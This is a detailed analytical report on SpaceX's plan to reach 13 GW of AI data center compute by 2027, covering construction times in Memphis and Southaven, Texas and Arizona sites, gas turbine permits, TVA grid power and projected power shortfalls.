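Cape Fear Advisors used SpaceX's own numbers to put the cost of reaching 13 GW at no less than $225 billion in 2027. Its main objection is that SpaceX has to spend the money before it has the capacity, and needs the capacity before customers pay. The investment newsletter Beyond The Hype (2026), in *SpaceX Tesla AI Buildout Looking Super Risky*, doubted that there would be enough customers. It estimated that Grok probably needs only a few hundred megawatts to answer its users, so the plan depends on outside customers paying premium prices. Anthropic and Google can leave their contracts at 90 days' notice. The newsletter expected Google to leave within weeks or months and Anthropic sometime in 2027, but it published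 these predictions on the morning of the October call, before Musk raised the target.

News coverage has been more favorable, with some reservations. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime* described the plan as doable "if the stars align," but mistakenly credited the analysis to SemiAccurate, a different technology publication. ServerNews repeated the wrong name, although it linked to SemiAnalysis. It also cautioned that the new buildings at Colossus II might not yet contain any GPU racks.

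Two banks had expected SpaceX to grow much more slowly. J.P. Morgan forecast about 9 GW of capacity on the ground by 2029, according to Hiru News. Morgan Stanley's Adam Jonas projected about 8 GW in 2028 and 16 GW by 2030, according to NextBigFuture's *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center*. Under Jonas's forecast, SpaceX would pass 13 GW around 2029, roughly two years later than Musk now plans. Both forecasts date from July, before Musk gave any figure for 2027, so neither bank was responding to SemiAnalysis.

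## How fast has SpaceX built around Memphis?

SemiAnalysis expects fast construction in 2027 because of what xAI, and then SpaceX, built in Memphis and Southaven. Six data centers there are running or were due to open by the end of 2026. SpaceX has needed roughly five to seven months to get a building of more than 400 MW fully running. The shorter times in SemiAnalysis's articles mostly cover only part of the work, such as finishing the walls or installing the cooling.

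| Site | Building | Work began | Processors running | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, Memphis | Reused factory | April 2024 | August 2024 | 0.14 GW in September 2024, 0.34 GW in July 2025 |
| Macrohard, Memphis | Reused warehouse | March 2025 | October 2025 | 0.21 GW at first, 0.43 GW by April 2026 |
| Macroharder, Southaven | Reused building | By January 2026 | June 2026 | Over 0.4 GW |
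| MiniHard, Memphis | New | March 2026 (walls) | October 2026 at the earliest, for the full load | 0.44–0.5 GW |
| Gun Range, Southaven | New | September 2026 (city approval) | Due end of November 2026 | Perhaps 0.44 GW |
| Spam, Southaven | Unclear | Unclear | Due December 2026 | Perhaps 0.44 GW |

All of these except the first belong to Colossus II. The capacities of Gun Range and Spam are estimates based on Musk's schedule for new processors.

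### The first Colossus

xAI made its reputation for speed by turning a former Electrolux factory into the first Colossus. In August Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues repeated the usual account, in which xAI built 300 MW there in 122 days.

SemiAnalysis has the build time about right, but the capacity xAI built in about 120 days was less than half what SemiAnalysis credits. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the start of construction to April 24, 2024, and puts the site's computing power 131 days later at 139 MW, enough for 100,000 GPUs. xAI doubled that by February 2025 and had 340 MW in July 2025, 15 months after construction started.

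Workers later replaced the site's early chillers with cooling towers. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's capacity dropped to 268 MW during the change, then recovered in November 2025.

### Macrohard and Macroharder

xAI began Colossus II by buying a one-million-square-foot warehouse on March 7, 2025. By August 22, it had installed enough chillers for about 200 MW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Crusoe 15 months. However, xAI had a head start because it began with a finished building.

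Epoch AI dates the first working cluster, 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, to about October 19, 2025, seven and a half months after the purchase. Another 110,000 processors, all GB300s, were running by early April 2026. Adding them took nearly six months, even though the building was already in use.

Musk calls this building Macrohard and the next one Macroharder. On January 8, 2026, the Mississippi Governor's Office announced in *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026) that xAI had bought the second building and was already converting it. By mid-June Epoch AI estimated that Colossus II had 946 MW, up from 490 MW ten weeks earlier. Most of the increase came from at least 220,000 GB300s, the number Musk later gave for Macroharder.

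That would make Macroharder SpaceX's fastest large project, taking a little over five months from the announcement to a full load of processors. Epoch AI couldn't see the processors, but it found enough cooling for about 850 MW and enough power generation for about 900 MW. It concluded that SpaceX had completed the expansion described in its prospectus on time.

### MiniHard

MiniHard is a better guide to 2027 because SpaceX built it from scratch. A 10 GW program will need mostly new buildings, since the number of empty factories and warehouses near a large power supply is limited. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues described MiniHard as Musk's first true greenfield project, meaning one on undeveloped land.

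MiniHard's walls started going up in March 2026. SemiAnalysis counts its figure of about five months from then, which leaves out design, land and foundations. On July 30, Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI has built another Memphis data center*, reported that the company had built it. A day earlier, Musk had said that MiniHard "will have" the same 220,000 GB300s as Macroharder in a denser layout. SpaceX's prospectus gives 220 MW for 110,000 GB300s, or 2 kW each. At that rate, MiniHard needs 440 MW, close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of 450 to 500 MW.

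Musk's later figures show that filling MiniHard with processors took longer than constructing the building. On September 25 he said Colossus II had 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, Wallstreetcn reported. Macrohard and Macroharder account for at least 330,000 of the GB300s, which leaves at most 110,000 for MiniHard, half its planned total. Musk expected another 220,000 to start up the following week, so MiniHard can't have been full before about October, seven months after its walls started going up.

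Seven months is still fast. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it allows 150 days after the roof is finished to fit out the halls, install racks, connect the network and begin operation. In mid-June it saw a half-finished roof on Colossus II's third building, apparently MiniHard, and forecast completion in late February 2027. If MiniHard filled up in October, SpaceX beat that forecast by more than four months.

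### Gun Range and Spam

SemiAnalysis's shortest build time, about four months for Gun Range, is a forecast. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in early November that the building "will take" that long.

Gun Range is probably the "data storage warehouse" that Southaven approved on September 1. The site is a former police training ground directly across from SpaceX's power plant. Strebig (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* that the building would cover roughly 660,000 square feet. In exchange for the 51-acre site, a SpaceX affiliate gave the city 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million for new facilities. Charlie Hoots, the only alderman to vote against the design, said he was concerned that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished."

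About two months later, Musk wrote that Gun Range was on course to open by the end of November and Spam in December. Gun Range would then open only three months after the city approved it. Spam is named after the canned meat made at the factory it will eventually replace (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). The wider Southaven project is expected to have six data centers.

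Musk's September schedule for Colossus II suggests how large Gun Range and Spam are. After the October batch, he expected 220,000 more GB300s in November and, if things went well, another 220,000 by late December. Those months match the two sites' opening dates, so each site may hold about 440 MW of processors, though SpaceX may be putting some of them in its older buildings.

It isn't clear whether Gun Range opened on time. Epoch AI's late-November estimate for all of Colossus II was 1,246 MW, which is too low to include a full Gun Range, but Epoch AI can be months behind events at this site.

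### What makes the speed possible?

Reusing buildings saved xAI the time it takes to pour foundations and put up a shell, but the buildings still needed cooling, wiring and power. MiniHard took only about two months longer than Macroharder, which suggests that SpaceX can do without an existing building. The comparison is rough because the two projects' timelines start at different stages.

Working on several things at once probably saves more time. At Macrohard, xAI was installing racks by July 2025, before the cooling was complete. In early September, Epoch AI saw gas turbines in place in Southaven that were not yet fully connected. By mid-October, the turbines, batteries and first cluster appeared ready. SpaceX's approach is faster than securing power before ordering processors, but it leaves expensive equipment idle if any one part is late.

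xAI also put its power plant across the state line. After opposition to turbines in Memphis, it bought a former Duke Energy plant in Southaven, where Mississippi regulators let it run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. Power lines connect the plant to the warehouse in Tennessee. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, xAI rented many of the turbines to get them sooner. The data centers came to depend on them. When opponents asked a court to shut the turbines down in May 2026, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them, Cleanview reported.

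The later projects have benefited from being close together. Gun Range is across the road from the power plant, and crews can move between sites. SpaceX also seems to be repeating one basic design, with 220,000 GB300s in each building. The design could work in another state, but a new site there wouldn't have the power plant or the crews nearby.

### Will Colossus II reach 2.4 GW by the end of 2026?

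SemiAnalysis projects that Colossus II will grow from 0.4 GW in January to 2.4 GW by the end of the year. Musk's September schedule implies almost exactly the same total, based on SpaceX's own figures of about 1.9 kW per GB200 and 2 kW per GB300.

| Stage in Musk's schedule | Processors at Colossus II | Computing power | Including the first Colossus |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 25 | 550,000 | 1.1 GW | 1.4 GW |
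| After the early October batch | 770,000 | 1.5 GW | 1.8 GW |
| After the November batch | 990,000 | 2.0 GW | 2.3 GW |
| After the December batch | 1,210,000 | 2.4 GW | 2.7 GW |

The match makes 2.4 GW plausible but also leaves the projection almost no room for delay. Musk said the December batch would arrive if the work went smoothly. Without that batch, Colossus II would end the year at about 2 GW and the whole company at 2.3 GW, below the 2.5 to 3 GW that Musk forecast in October.

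SpaceX could still report 2.4 GW of processors at Colossus II before they are all working, because nameplate compute includes every installed GPU. It may have done something similar on September 30, when it reported 1.7 GW, although Musk's count five days earlier comes to 1.4 GW. Processors from the October batch that were installed but not yet switched on could explain most of the difference.

Epoch AI gives lower estimates for the site, 239 MW in January and 946 MW in June. Its late-November figure would have to nearly double in a month to reach 2.4 GW. SemiAnalysis's starting figure of 0.4 GW is closer to the cooling capacity that Epoch AI saw in January, about 350 MW, than to the power of the processors then running.

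Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For Colossus II in November, that gives a range of 0.9 to 1.7 GW. The 1.5 GW implied by Musk's schedule after October is within this range, so the two sources don't really conflict. A total of 2.4 GW would be well outside it and would require SpaceX to have added several hundred megawatts that Epoch AI had not yet counted.

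Epoch AI's estimates also change in large steps. On November 6, it still put Colossus II at 946 MW and ranked it below Amazon's New Carlisle site. Later that month, it raised the estimate to 1,246 MW, which made Colossus II the largest AI data center on its list, though SpaceX had probably passed New Carlisle weeks earlier.

### How well has SpaceX kept to its own dates?

Musk has often been about half a year early when announcing how many gigawatts a whole site has or will have. His dates for individual batches of processors have been more reliable, although there are fewer to check.

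| Announcement | What happened |
|---|---|
| Colossus II is a gigawatt cluster (January 2026) | About 0.24 GW was running; the site reached roughly 1 GW between June and September |
| Colossus II will have 1.5 GW in April 2026 | All of SpaceX had 1.4 GW at the end of June; Colossus II probably reached 1.5 GW around October |
| A million GPUs in Memphis by 2026 | 780,000 in late September, and a million with the October batch |
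| 220,000 more GB300s in early October 2026 | Consistent with SpaceX's projection of close to 2 GW at the end of October |

The April date is the one Musk most clearly missed. He promised it in the January 17 post announcing that Colossus II was open, which 3DTested reproduced. SpaceX's quarterly reports show that in June the entire company still had less capacity than he had promised for one site in April.

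The million-GPU plan is harder to judge. If "by 2026" meant the start of the year, xAI was about nine months late. If it meant some time during the year, SpaceX was on time.

SpaceX plans to add 0.83 to 0.88 GW a month in 2027, so a six-month delay would leave it with around 8 GW at the end of the year, about 5 GW short of the 13 GW target. Eight gigawatts would still be a very large amount to build in a year, and close to the lower end of what Musk suggested in August.

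### Can SpaceX build this fast in many places?

SpaceX has so far worked on only a few large buildings at a time. MiniHard's walls were going up while crews fitted out Macroharder, and Gun Range and Spam overlapped in the fall, alongside the work at Starbase. Adding 10 GW in 2027 would take about 23 buildings of 440 MW each. If each took five months, SpaceX would have nine or ten under way at any time, and if each took seven, about 13. Fewer, larger buildings would each need more equipment and probably more time. Even Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote in August that building more than 10 GW in a year "will be a different story."

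Musk thinks SpaceX's rocket-building skills will transfer to data centers. He told investors in August that data centers were a "trivial problem" next to rockets, and compared SpaceX with the New York Yankees playing a Little League team, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX knows how to make complicated machines in volume, which should help it build data centers to a repeated design. But rocket engineering doesn't speed up county approvals or supply electricians where they are scarce.

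Labor already seems tight around Memphis. In an internal email from early October, SpaceX offered employees 20% extra pay for six-week assignments at the Memphis and Southaven sites, EconoTimes reported, citing Business Insider. The company is also trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to house construction workers. Temporary transfers can help finish two or three buildings, but building ten at once would require far more workers than SpaceX can borrow from its other businesses.

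Management may be harder to scale than labor. Musk said in October that he was spending up to four days a week in Memphis to speed up Colossus II (Cardozo, 2026, *Elon Musk dijo que pasa hasta cuatro días a la semana*). He can't do that at several campuses in the same week. He has replaced several data center leaders with executives from the rocket and satellite businesses after "some civil engineering concerns," according to The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out*. The new managers may be better at running many projects at once, but SpaceX can't count on all the people responsible for its record in Memphis.

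Land is the easiest of these constraints to relieve with money, as the swap in Southaven showed, but large new campuses still need local approval. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that SpaceX has requested up to 6 GW for a proposed campus in Cochise County, Arizona, which Musk named Colossus 3 on November 27. The county had scheduled a vote for December 9, but Arizona's attorney general asked it to wait. SpaceX says the project would involve $3.6 billion of grid upgrades, and gas turbines may supply the site in the meantime.

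If the county approved the Arizona campus in December and SpaceX matched its Memphis times, the first building could be running by the middle of 2027. To get near 6 GW by the end of that year, SpaceX would have to start about a dozen buildings there by early summer. It has done nothing close to that around Memphis, and in Arizona it would begin without its own power plant next door.

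## Can Starbase and the TeraFab site take data centers?

SpaceX is further along in Texas than in Arizona. Near Brownsville, at the state's southern tip, it is already installing turbines for a data center that could supply about 0.6 GW of the 13 GW by the end of 2027. It has also applied for a much larger power plant there, but it probably can't finish most of that in time. There is much less evidence for a data center at TeraFab, the chip factory planned in Grimes County, northwest of Houston.

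### What is SpaceX building at Starbase?

Starbase is the company town on the Gulf coast where SpaceX builds and launches Starship, its largest rocket. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that SpaceX is "repurposing" its Starship campuses for data centers, and they show a satellite image of Starbase from October 29. Their September note gives a total of 2 GW or more for Colossus II and Starbase. If the Colossus II share were Gun Range and Spam, at perhaps 0.44 GW each, Starbase would make up the other 1.1 GW or more.

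On September 8, SpaceX asked the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's environmental regulator, to authorize 35 gas turbines at a "Boca Chica Facility." The filing was an early hint of what the construction was for. The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026) noted that the filing never mentions a data center but gives the site the industry code for computer processing.

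The purpose was clear by November, because the city of Starbase had scheduled a public hearing on a tax break for a data center and power plant (Garcia, 2026, *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center project in Starbase*). SpaceX expects to invest $24 billion in the first phase alone. *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) reports, based on satellite images, that SpaceX had already begun installing the turbines when TCEQ approved them on November 16.

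The construction in SemiAnalysis's image is probably this project. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build a s $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer* places the site within Starbase's city limits. The dates also fit. Basenor's *SpaceX Breaks Ground on New Site Near Brownsville Port* shows crews grading land beside Highway 4 on September 4, and SemiAnalysis says no data hall had risen above ground when it wrote to clients ten days later.

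### Is SpaceX really reusing a rocket campus?

The data center site is about 13 miles west of the Starship launch pad, next to the Port of Brownsville. SpaceX vice president Sheila McCorkle told Brownsville officials that the company would not launch rockets or test engines there, the San Antonio Current reported. SpaceX is adding a new industrial site near its rocket campus, so "repurposing" overstates the connection. The distance leaves the data center less exposed to launch accidents than it would be beside the pad.

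SpaceX still gains from already being in the area. It has 444 acres in an industrial corridor with a ship channel, through which it can bring in heavy equipment. It also has construction experience nearby, though its job postings suggest that its rocket crews can't do all the data center work. Over the summer it advertised at Starbase for a data center mechanical engineer and for a power plant engineer who had worked with data center loads.

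Its biggest local advantage may be political. The land used to be part of Brownsville, which was considering a 90-day moratorium on data centers and rules that could have limited each one to five acres and kept it at least a mile from homes. Three days before officials were due to discuss the moratorium, SpaceX asked them to remove the 444 acres from the city. In return, it offered to invest up to $220 million in Brownsville's water supply, but only if they agreed that day. When McCorkle refused to give commissioners the 72 hours they asked for, they approved the deal unanimously without knowing what SpaceX would build.

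Brownsville gave up its power to zone, permit and tax the site. KRGV's *SpaceX to build $24 billion data center in South Texas, sidestepping moratorium* (2026) links that decision directly to the data center. The site is now under the authority of Starbase, where SpaceX executives run the city government. The city will hold its hearing on the tax break on December 9.

Cameron County has been less accommodating. Its commissioners voted 3–2 in November against even discussing a ten-year exemption from all county property tax (Edwards, 2026, *Texas county blocks tax break for SpaceX data center*). The vote makes the project more expensive but doesn't stop construction.

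The location also has practical drawbacks. Water is scarce, which Brownsville's mayor gave as the reason for accepting SpaceX's offer. The turbine plant won't have a grid connection, so the data center can't draw on the grid when turbines fail or need maintenance. SpaceX advertised for a lawyer to work on gas pipelines, fuel supply, water and electrical transmission for its Brownsville data center, which suggests that it still had much to arrange. Fiber connections would matter most if customers used the site to answer requests from the public, because a cluster that trains models exchanges most of its data internally.

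### How much could Starbase supply by the end of 2027?

SpaceX appears to be planning two data centers at the site. 凤凰网's *SpaceX为Starmind数据中心申请燃料电池供电* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, describes one that would use conventional AI chips and run on turbines. The other would run on fuel cells and serve Starmind, SpaceX's planned network of data centers in orbit.

The turbine-powered center is the one SpaceX could finish first. Its permit covers two stages:

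| Stage | Turbines | Rated output | Computing power at a PUE of 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 35 mobile or smaller units | 748 MW | 650 MW |
| Permanent | 8 GE Vernova 7E units | 708 MW | 616 MW |

Those are upper limits, because a plant with no grid connection needs spare turbines. The temporary plant could support about 600 MW of computing with two of its largest units out of service. The permanent plant would lose an eighth of its output whenever one turbine stopped. The filing specifies eight new turbines for the permanent plant, and Thomas describes the same arrangement. According to 凤凰网, TechCrunch instead reported that eight of the original 35 turbines would stay, which would mean a much smaller plant.

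SpaceX's filing lists the start dates for construction and operation as "TBD." If the first building takes five to seven months from the September grading, as similar projects did around Memphis, it could be running between February and April 2027. That would leave SpaceX the rest of the year to use all the turbine power.

But the permit falls well short of the 1.1 GW or more that SemiAnalysis's September note seems to imply. Starbase needs another power source to reach that figure, and on November 13 SpaceX asked TCEQ for permission to use about 4.3 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy. The cells turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it.

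At a PUE of 1.15, 4.3 GW could run about 3.7 GW of computing, more than a quarter of the 13 GW target. SpaceX is unlikely to have most of that capacity by the end of 2027, because Bloom can't make fuel cells that fast. Сизов (2026) reports in *SpaceX хоче забезпечити центр обробки даних Starmind "брудною" енергією* that Bloom expects to be making 4 to 5 GW of them a year by the end of 2027, about twice today's rate. If production rises steadily, Bloom will make roughly 3 to 3.75 GW in 2027, so SpaceX couldn't get 4.3 GW even if it bought every unit.

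Bloom also has other customers waiting. Oracle has contracted for 1.2 GW, and deliveries for a 900 MW agreement with NTT DATA start in 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Starbase Permit Request Lists 4.3 GW of Bloom Energy Fuel Cells* (2026). Neither SpaceX nor Bloom has confirmed a contract or a delivery schedule, so the order may not exist yet. On the generous assumption that SpaceX secured a third of Bloom's 2027 output, it could add about 1 GW of computing.

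The permit could also take longer than SpaceX wants. Federal rules are looser for projects that emit less than 250 tons a year of each major pollutant, and SpaceX has kept both of its projects below that threshold. The permit limits the temporary turbines to about 249 tons of nitrogen oxides, and the fuel cells would emit another 57 tons. TCEQ could count the two together, for a total of about 306 tons, which is above the threshold. SpaceX argues that the projects are economically independent and that TCEQ should review them separately.

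Politics could delay it further. TCEQ took ten weeks to approve the turbines, a period that included part of a statewide pause on data center permits. Another ten weeks from November 13 would end around January 21, 2027, two days after Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa takes office. Hinojosa has promised to halt data center approvals until lawmakers pass stronger protections.

Even a finished Starmind center might add little to SpaceX's cloud business. Сизов reports that it would use chips SpaceX is designing for its satellites and would train the AI models the satellites will run. SpaceX would therefore be using the chips for its own work. They also might not count toward the 13 GW, because nameplate compute counts GPUs.

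The $24 billion budget fits a project the size of the turbine plant better than one running on 4.3 GW of fuel cells. Cape Fear Advisors' minimum cost for the 2027 expansion works out to about $22 billion per gigawatt, so $24 billion would buy roughly 1.1 GW. *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells* (Walton, 2026) nevertheless connects the fuel cells to the $24 billion project. If that is right, the budget probably leaves out most of the processors or covers only part of the fuel cell plan. Tom's Hardware's headline describes a 10 GW site, about twice the power in SpaceX's two applications.

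### What is planned at TeraFab?

SpaceX confirmed in August that it would build the TeraFab chip factory (Lee, 2026, *Texas lands $17B SpaceX plant to bolster chip production*). *SpaceX Plans Grimes County, Texas, Terafab Operations* (Area Development, 2026) describes a $16.8 billion investment in a facility of about 100 million square feet, with at least 3,000 jobs. The factory would make chips for Tesla's robots and driverless taxis and for SpaceX's orbital data centers.

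The Grimes County commissioners had already voted 4–1 on June 3 for a tax agreement, which Tom's Hardware described as a 35-year exemption from all county property tax. Musk said at the time that SpaceX was still considering other locations. County Judge Joe Fauth called the project "a generational change for Grimes County" in the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County*.

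SemiAnalysis expects SpaceX to build a data center at the site too and rent it to outside companies. It cites local filings as the source of its clip of SpaceX representatives talking to Grimes County officials. Such a conversation can show what a company is considering, but not that it has ordered equipment or started work.

Written records give some support to the idea that the TeraFab site could host data centers. Texas Border Business' *SpaceX’s Proposed $55 Billion Terafab Project Moves Forward in Texas* reports that the June agreement covers a "semiconductor manufacturing and advanced computing facility." "Advanced computing facility" could mean a data center, but it could also mean facilities that support the factory, since designing and testing AI chips takes a good deal of computing.

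State tax records suggest the project is for manufacturing. In a letter recommending a tax agreement for the first phase, Texas deputy comptroller Lisa Craven listed the project under the industry code for semiconductor manufacturing, and Craven used the same code for the second phase. A factory's main industry code doesn't rule out a data center on the same land, but at Starbase the project's industry code was an early clue that SpaceX was building a data center there.

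Hiring is weaker evidence. eWeek's *SpaceX Plans New Texas AI Data Center, Report Says* relayed July reports that SpaceX had moved data center employees to Texas and was recruiting for data center construction in Austin, Bastrop and Conroe. Conroe is in the county next to Grimes, but the staff could work on any of SpaceX's Texas projects.

If the Starbase data center trains the models for Starmind, SpaceX wouldn't need a second one in Texas for that job. Renting the second center to outside customers would then be natural, though SpaceX could also use it for Grok.

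SemiAnalysis also calls TeraFab a "10GW+" project, but it uses that figure for the chip factory. The figure doesn't indicate the size of a data center there, so it doesn't count toward SpaceX's computing capacity.

### How much of the 13 GW could come from Texas?

The three projects deserve different grades, because SpaceX has a permit and visible construction for only one of them.

| Project | Grade | Possible computing power by the end of 2027 |
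|---|---|---|
| Turbine-powered center at Starbase | Confirmed | About 0.6 GW |
| Starmind center at Starbase | Plan confirmed, delivery in 2027 conjectured | 0 to 1 GW |
| Data center at TeraFab | Conjectured | 0 to 0.44 GW |

The upper figure for TeraFab assumes one building the size of MiniHard. SpaceX would have to start building its walls by about the end of May 2027 to fill it with processors that year. A sensible forecast would leave TeraFab out until SpaceX applies for permits or starts building a data center there.

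Together the three could supply between 0.6 and 2 GW, or 5% to 16% of the target. SemiAnalysis probably already counts the turbine-powered center in its figure of 3.6 GW under construction. If so, only Starmind and TeraFab could supply part of the 7.7 GW that SpaceX had not started building as of early November. Even if both reached their upper figures, SpaceX would still need more than 6 GW from additional buildings around Memphis, the proposed Arizona campus or other sites.

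## Where would the electricity come from, and could permits or courts stop it?

SpaceX powers Colossus II mostly with its own gas turbines, and SemiAnalysis expects it to power the 2027 sites the same way. Colossus II could be several hundred megawatts short of power in summer 2027, after the last temporary turbines are removed. SpaceX would need 14.3 to 15 GW of electricity for the full 13 GW of compute, while SemiAnalysis counts a little over 8 GW. Lawsuits haven't shut the turbines down, but a federal judge has rejected the exemption that let SpaceX run them without air permits.

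### Why does SpaceX generate its own power?

A data center normally buys electricity from a utility, which may first have to build substations and power lines. Cleanview, an energy-data company, puts the wait for grid power in Virginia at more than five years. According to its profile *Colossus 1 & 2*, utilities told Musk's team that powering the first Colossus would take years, and xAI brought in mobile gas generators instead.

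Onsite gas generation replaces the utility with turbines next to the data center. A turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. The temporary turbines at Southaven came on trailers and are rated at 16 to 30 MW each.

SpaceX has a strong reason to hurry. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* cites a Cleanview estimate that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, opening 100 MW six months early would bring in $500 million to $600 million.

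Trailer-mounted turbines waste fuel because the heat in their exhaust is lost. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to make more electricity and can be about 1.5 times as efficient.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected SpaceX to rely "extensively" on onsite gas for its 2027 expansion. SpaceX tends to settle a site's power supply during construction, or "mid-flight" as Knuhtsen and colleagues put it. This can work if turbines are available at short notice and a regulator lets SpaceX run them straight away, as was the case at Southaven.

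### How did the Southaven plant grow?

The Southaven plant quickly outgrew its original plan. In August 2025, a consultant told Mississippi's environmental regulator that the company planned 16 temporary turbines, according to a letter to Musk from Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House energy committee. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 27 turbines totaling about 495 MW in February 2026, and 69 totaling more than 1.2 GW in July.

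The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order*, a July 30 settlement with a SpaceX subsidiary, lists all 69 turbines, with a combined rating of 1,776 MW and an expected output of about 1,700 MW. SemiAnalysis's "more than 1.2 GW" was true but understated the July total by about a third.

None of the 69 turbines had an air permit. In July 2025 the state regulator, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ), accepted that turbines on trailers were "mobile sources" and needed no permit if each stayed 12 months or less. The July 2026 order set a retirement date for every turbine and barred SpaceX from bringing more mobile units to the site.

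| Date | Mobile turbines still allowed | Rated capacity |
|---|---|---|
| July 15, 2026 | 69 | 1.78 GW |
| September 1, 2026 | 58 | 1.49 GW |
| January 1, 2027 | 42 | 1.20 GW |
| May 1, 2027 | 24 | 0.70 GW |
| June 1, 2027 | 11 | 0.32 GW |
| July 15, 2027 | 0 | 0 |

SpaceX met the first deadlines. Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*, reported on August 31 that the company had removed 11 turbines, the number due out that month. The harder deadlines fall between January and the end of May 2027, when SpaceX has to give up nearly 0.9 GW.

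A permanent plant on the same land should replace the mobile turbines. SpaceX has a permit for 41 turbines there, totaling 1.24 GW: 17 of 16.5 MW, 16 of 35 MW and eight of 50 MW. MDEQ said at least 27 were under construction in July, according to Scientific American. The order cites "supply chain challenges" that have delayed some of the permanent turbines, so it lets 13 mobile turbines stay past their original 12 months, until the end of 2026.

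ServerNews reported 89 turbines in November. That would match the 58 remaining mobile units plus 31 of the permanent ones, though some may not have been ready to run.

### How much can the TVA grid add?

Until recently, Colossus II had no utility power. The local grid belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility that already supplied the first Colossus through Memphis's city utility. TVA's board authorized up to 150 MW more for xAI in February 2026, according to WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants*, and Cleanview estimates that the first Colossus can now draw 300 MW.

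SpaceX then asked TVA to supply Colossus II directly, Hardiman reported in *SpaceXAI asks for more power*. On November 29 Musk posted that a 500-kilovolt connection would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power" (quoted in Faisal, *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*, 2026). For comparison, electricity demand in all of Memphis peaks at around 2 GW. By December 1 the campus was drawing TVA power, according to The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026).

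The gigawatt figure comes from Musk, and TVA had given no figure in megawatts when he posted, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). The line's voltage shows that it can carry a lot of power, but not how much TVA has agreed to deliver or whether TVA can cut the supply when demand is high.

TVA's own records don't make clear whether its board's August 20 approval was specific to Colossus II. The list of board actions includes the entry "Approved Load Greater than 100 megawatts" without further detail. Voltgrid News connects that approval to Colossus II, but Nashville Scene describes a new policy for all facilities above 100 MW.

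TVA also has other demand to meet. It was building 4.12 GW of new capacity in August (TVA, 2026), so a full gigawatt for SpaceX would equal about a quarter of that. TVA says the connection shouldn't affect Memphis's electricity rates, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid*.

Even with a full gigawatt from TVA, SpaceX would still need the permanent turbines this winter. If Colossus II reaches 2.4 GW of computing at the end of December, as SemiAnalysis projects, it will need 2.6 to 2.8 GW of electricity at full load. TVA and the 42 mobile turbines that can stay into 2027 would provide about 2.2 GW. The permanent turbines would have to supply the other 0.4 to 0.6 GW by New Year.

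### Why could Colossus II be 300 MW short?

SemiAnalysis worked through a similar problem for summer 2027 in an example dated November 14. It assumed TVA would cover 1.2 GW, leaving 1.3 GW of computing to run on gas. By then the mobile turbines will be gone, and SpaceX will have only the 1.24 GW permanent plant.

The two figures look almost equal, but 1.3 GW is computing power and 1.24 GW is a rating. Cooling and losses raise the first number, and real operating conditions lower the second. With a PUE of 1.10 to 1.15 and turbines that produce 5% to 10% less than their rating, the sum becomes:

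Electricity needed: 1.3 GW × 1.10 to 1.15 = 1.43 to 1.50 GW

Gas power available: 1.24 GW × 0.90 to 0.95 = 1.12 to 1.18 GW

Shortfall: 0.25 to 0.38 GW

The shortfall passes 300 MW if either the PUE or the output loss is at the high end of its range.

A loss of 5% to 10% is a reasonable estimate, though it may be too low. Turbines lose output in hot weather because warm air is thinner, so they take in less of it. The Mississippi order lists one model, the Solar Titan 130, with a rating of 16.48 MW but an expected output of 13 MW, a loss of 21%. The rating assumes a temperature of 59 °F, much cooler than a summer afternoon in Memphis. The permanent plant will have 17 turbines of the same family. If they lose as much, that alone will cut the plant's output by about 59 MW, or nearly 5%. The calculation also leaves no turbine in reserve.

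The grid assumption matters more. SemiAnalysis's example subtracts 1.2 GW of TVA power directly from the computing load, which assumes that TVA would supply additional electricity to cool those machines. If TVA delivers only 1.2 GW in total, part of it has to run the cooling. Musk's figure is lower still.

| What TVA provides | Shortfall at 2.5 GW of computing |
|---|---|
| Enough for 1.2 GW of computing and its cooling | 0.25–0.38 GW |
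| 1.2 GW in total | 0.37–0.56 GW |
| 1.0 GW in total | 0.57–0.76 GW |

These are shortfalls at full load, but processors don't all run at full power all the time. If the site averaged 90% of its maximum draw, it would need nearly 0.3 GW less, which would remove most of the gap in the first row. SpaceX could also slow some processors on the hottest days, though customers paying for whole clusters would probably object if it did so often.

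More generation would be a better solution, but the July order bars SpaceX from bringing trailers back to the Southaven plant. SpaceX would need a larger share of TVA's power, a permit for additional permanent turbines, or a supply from another site.

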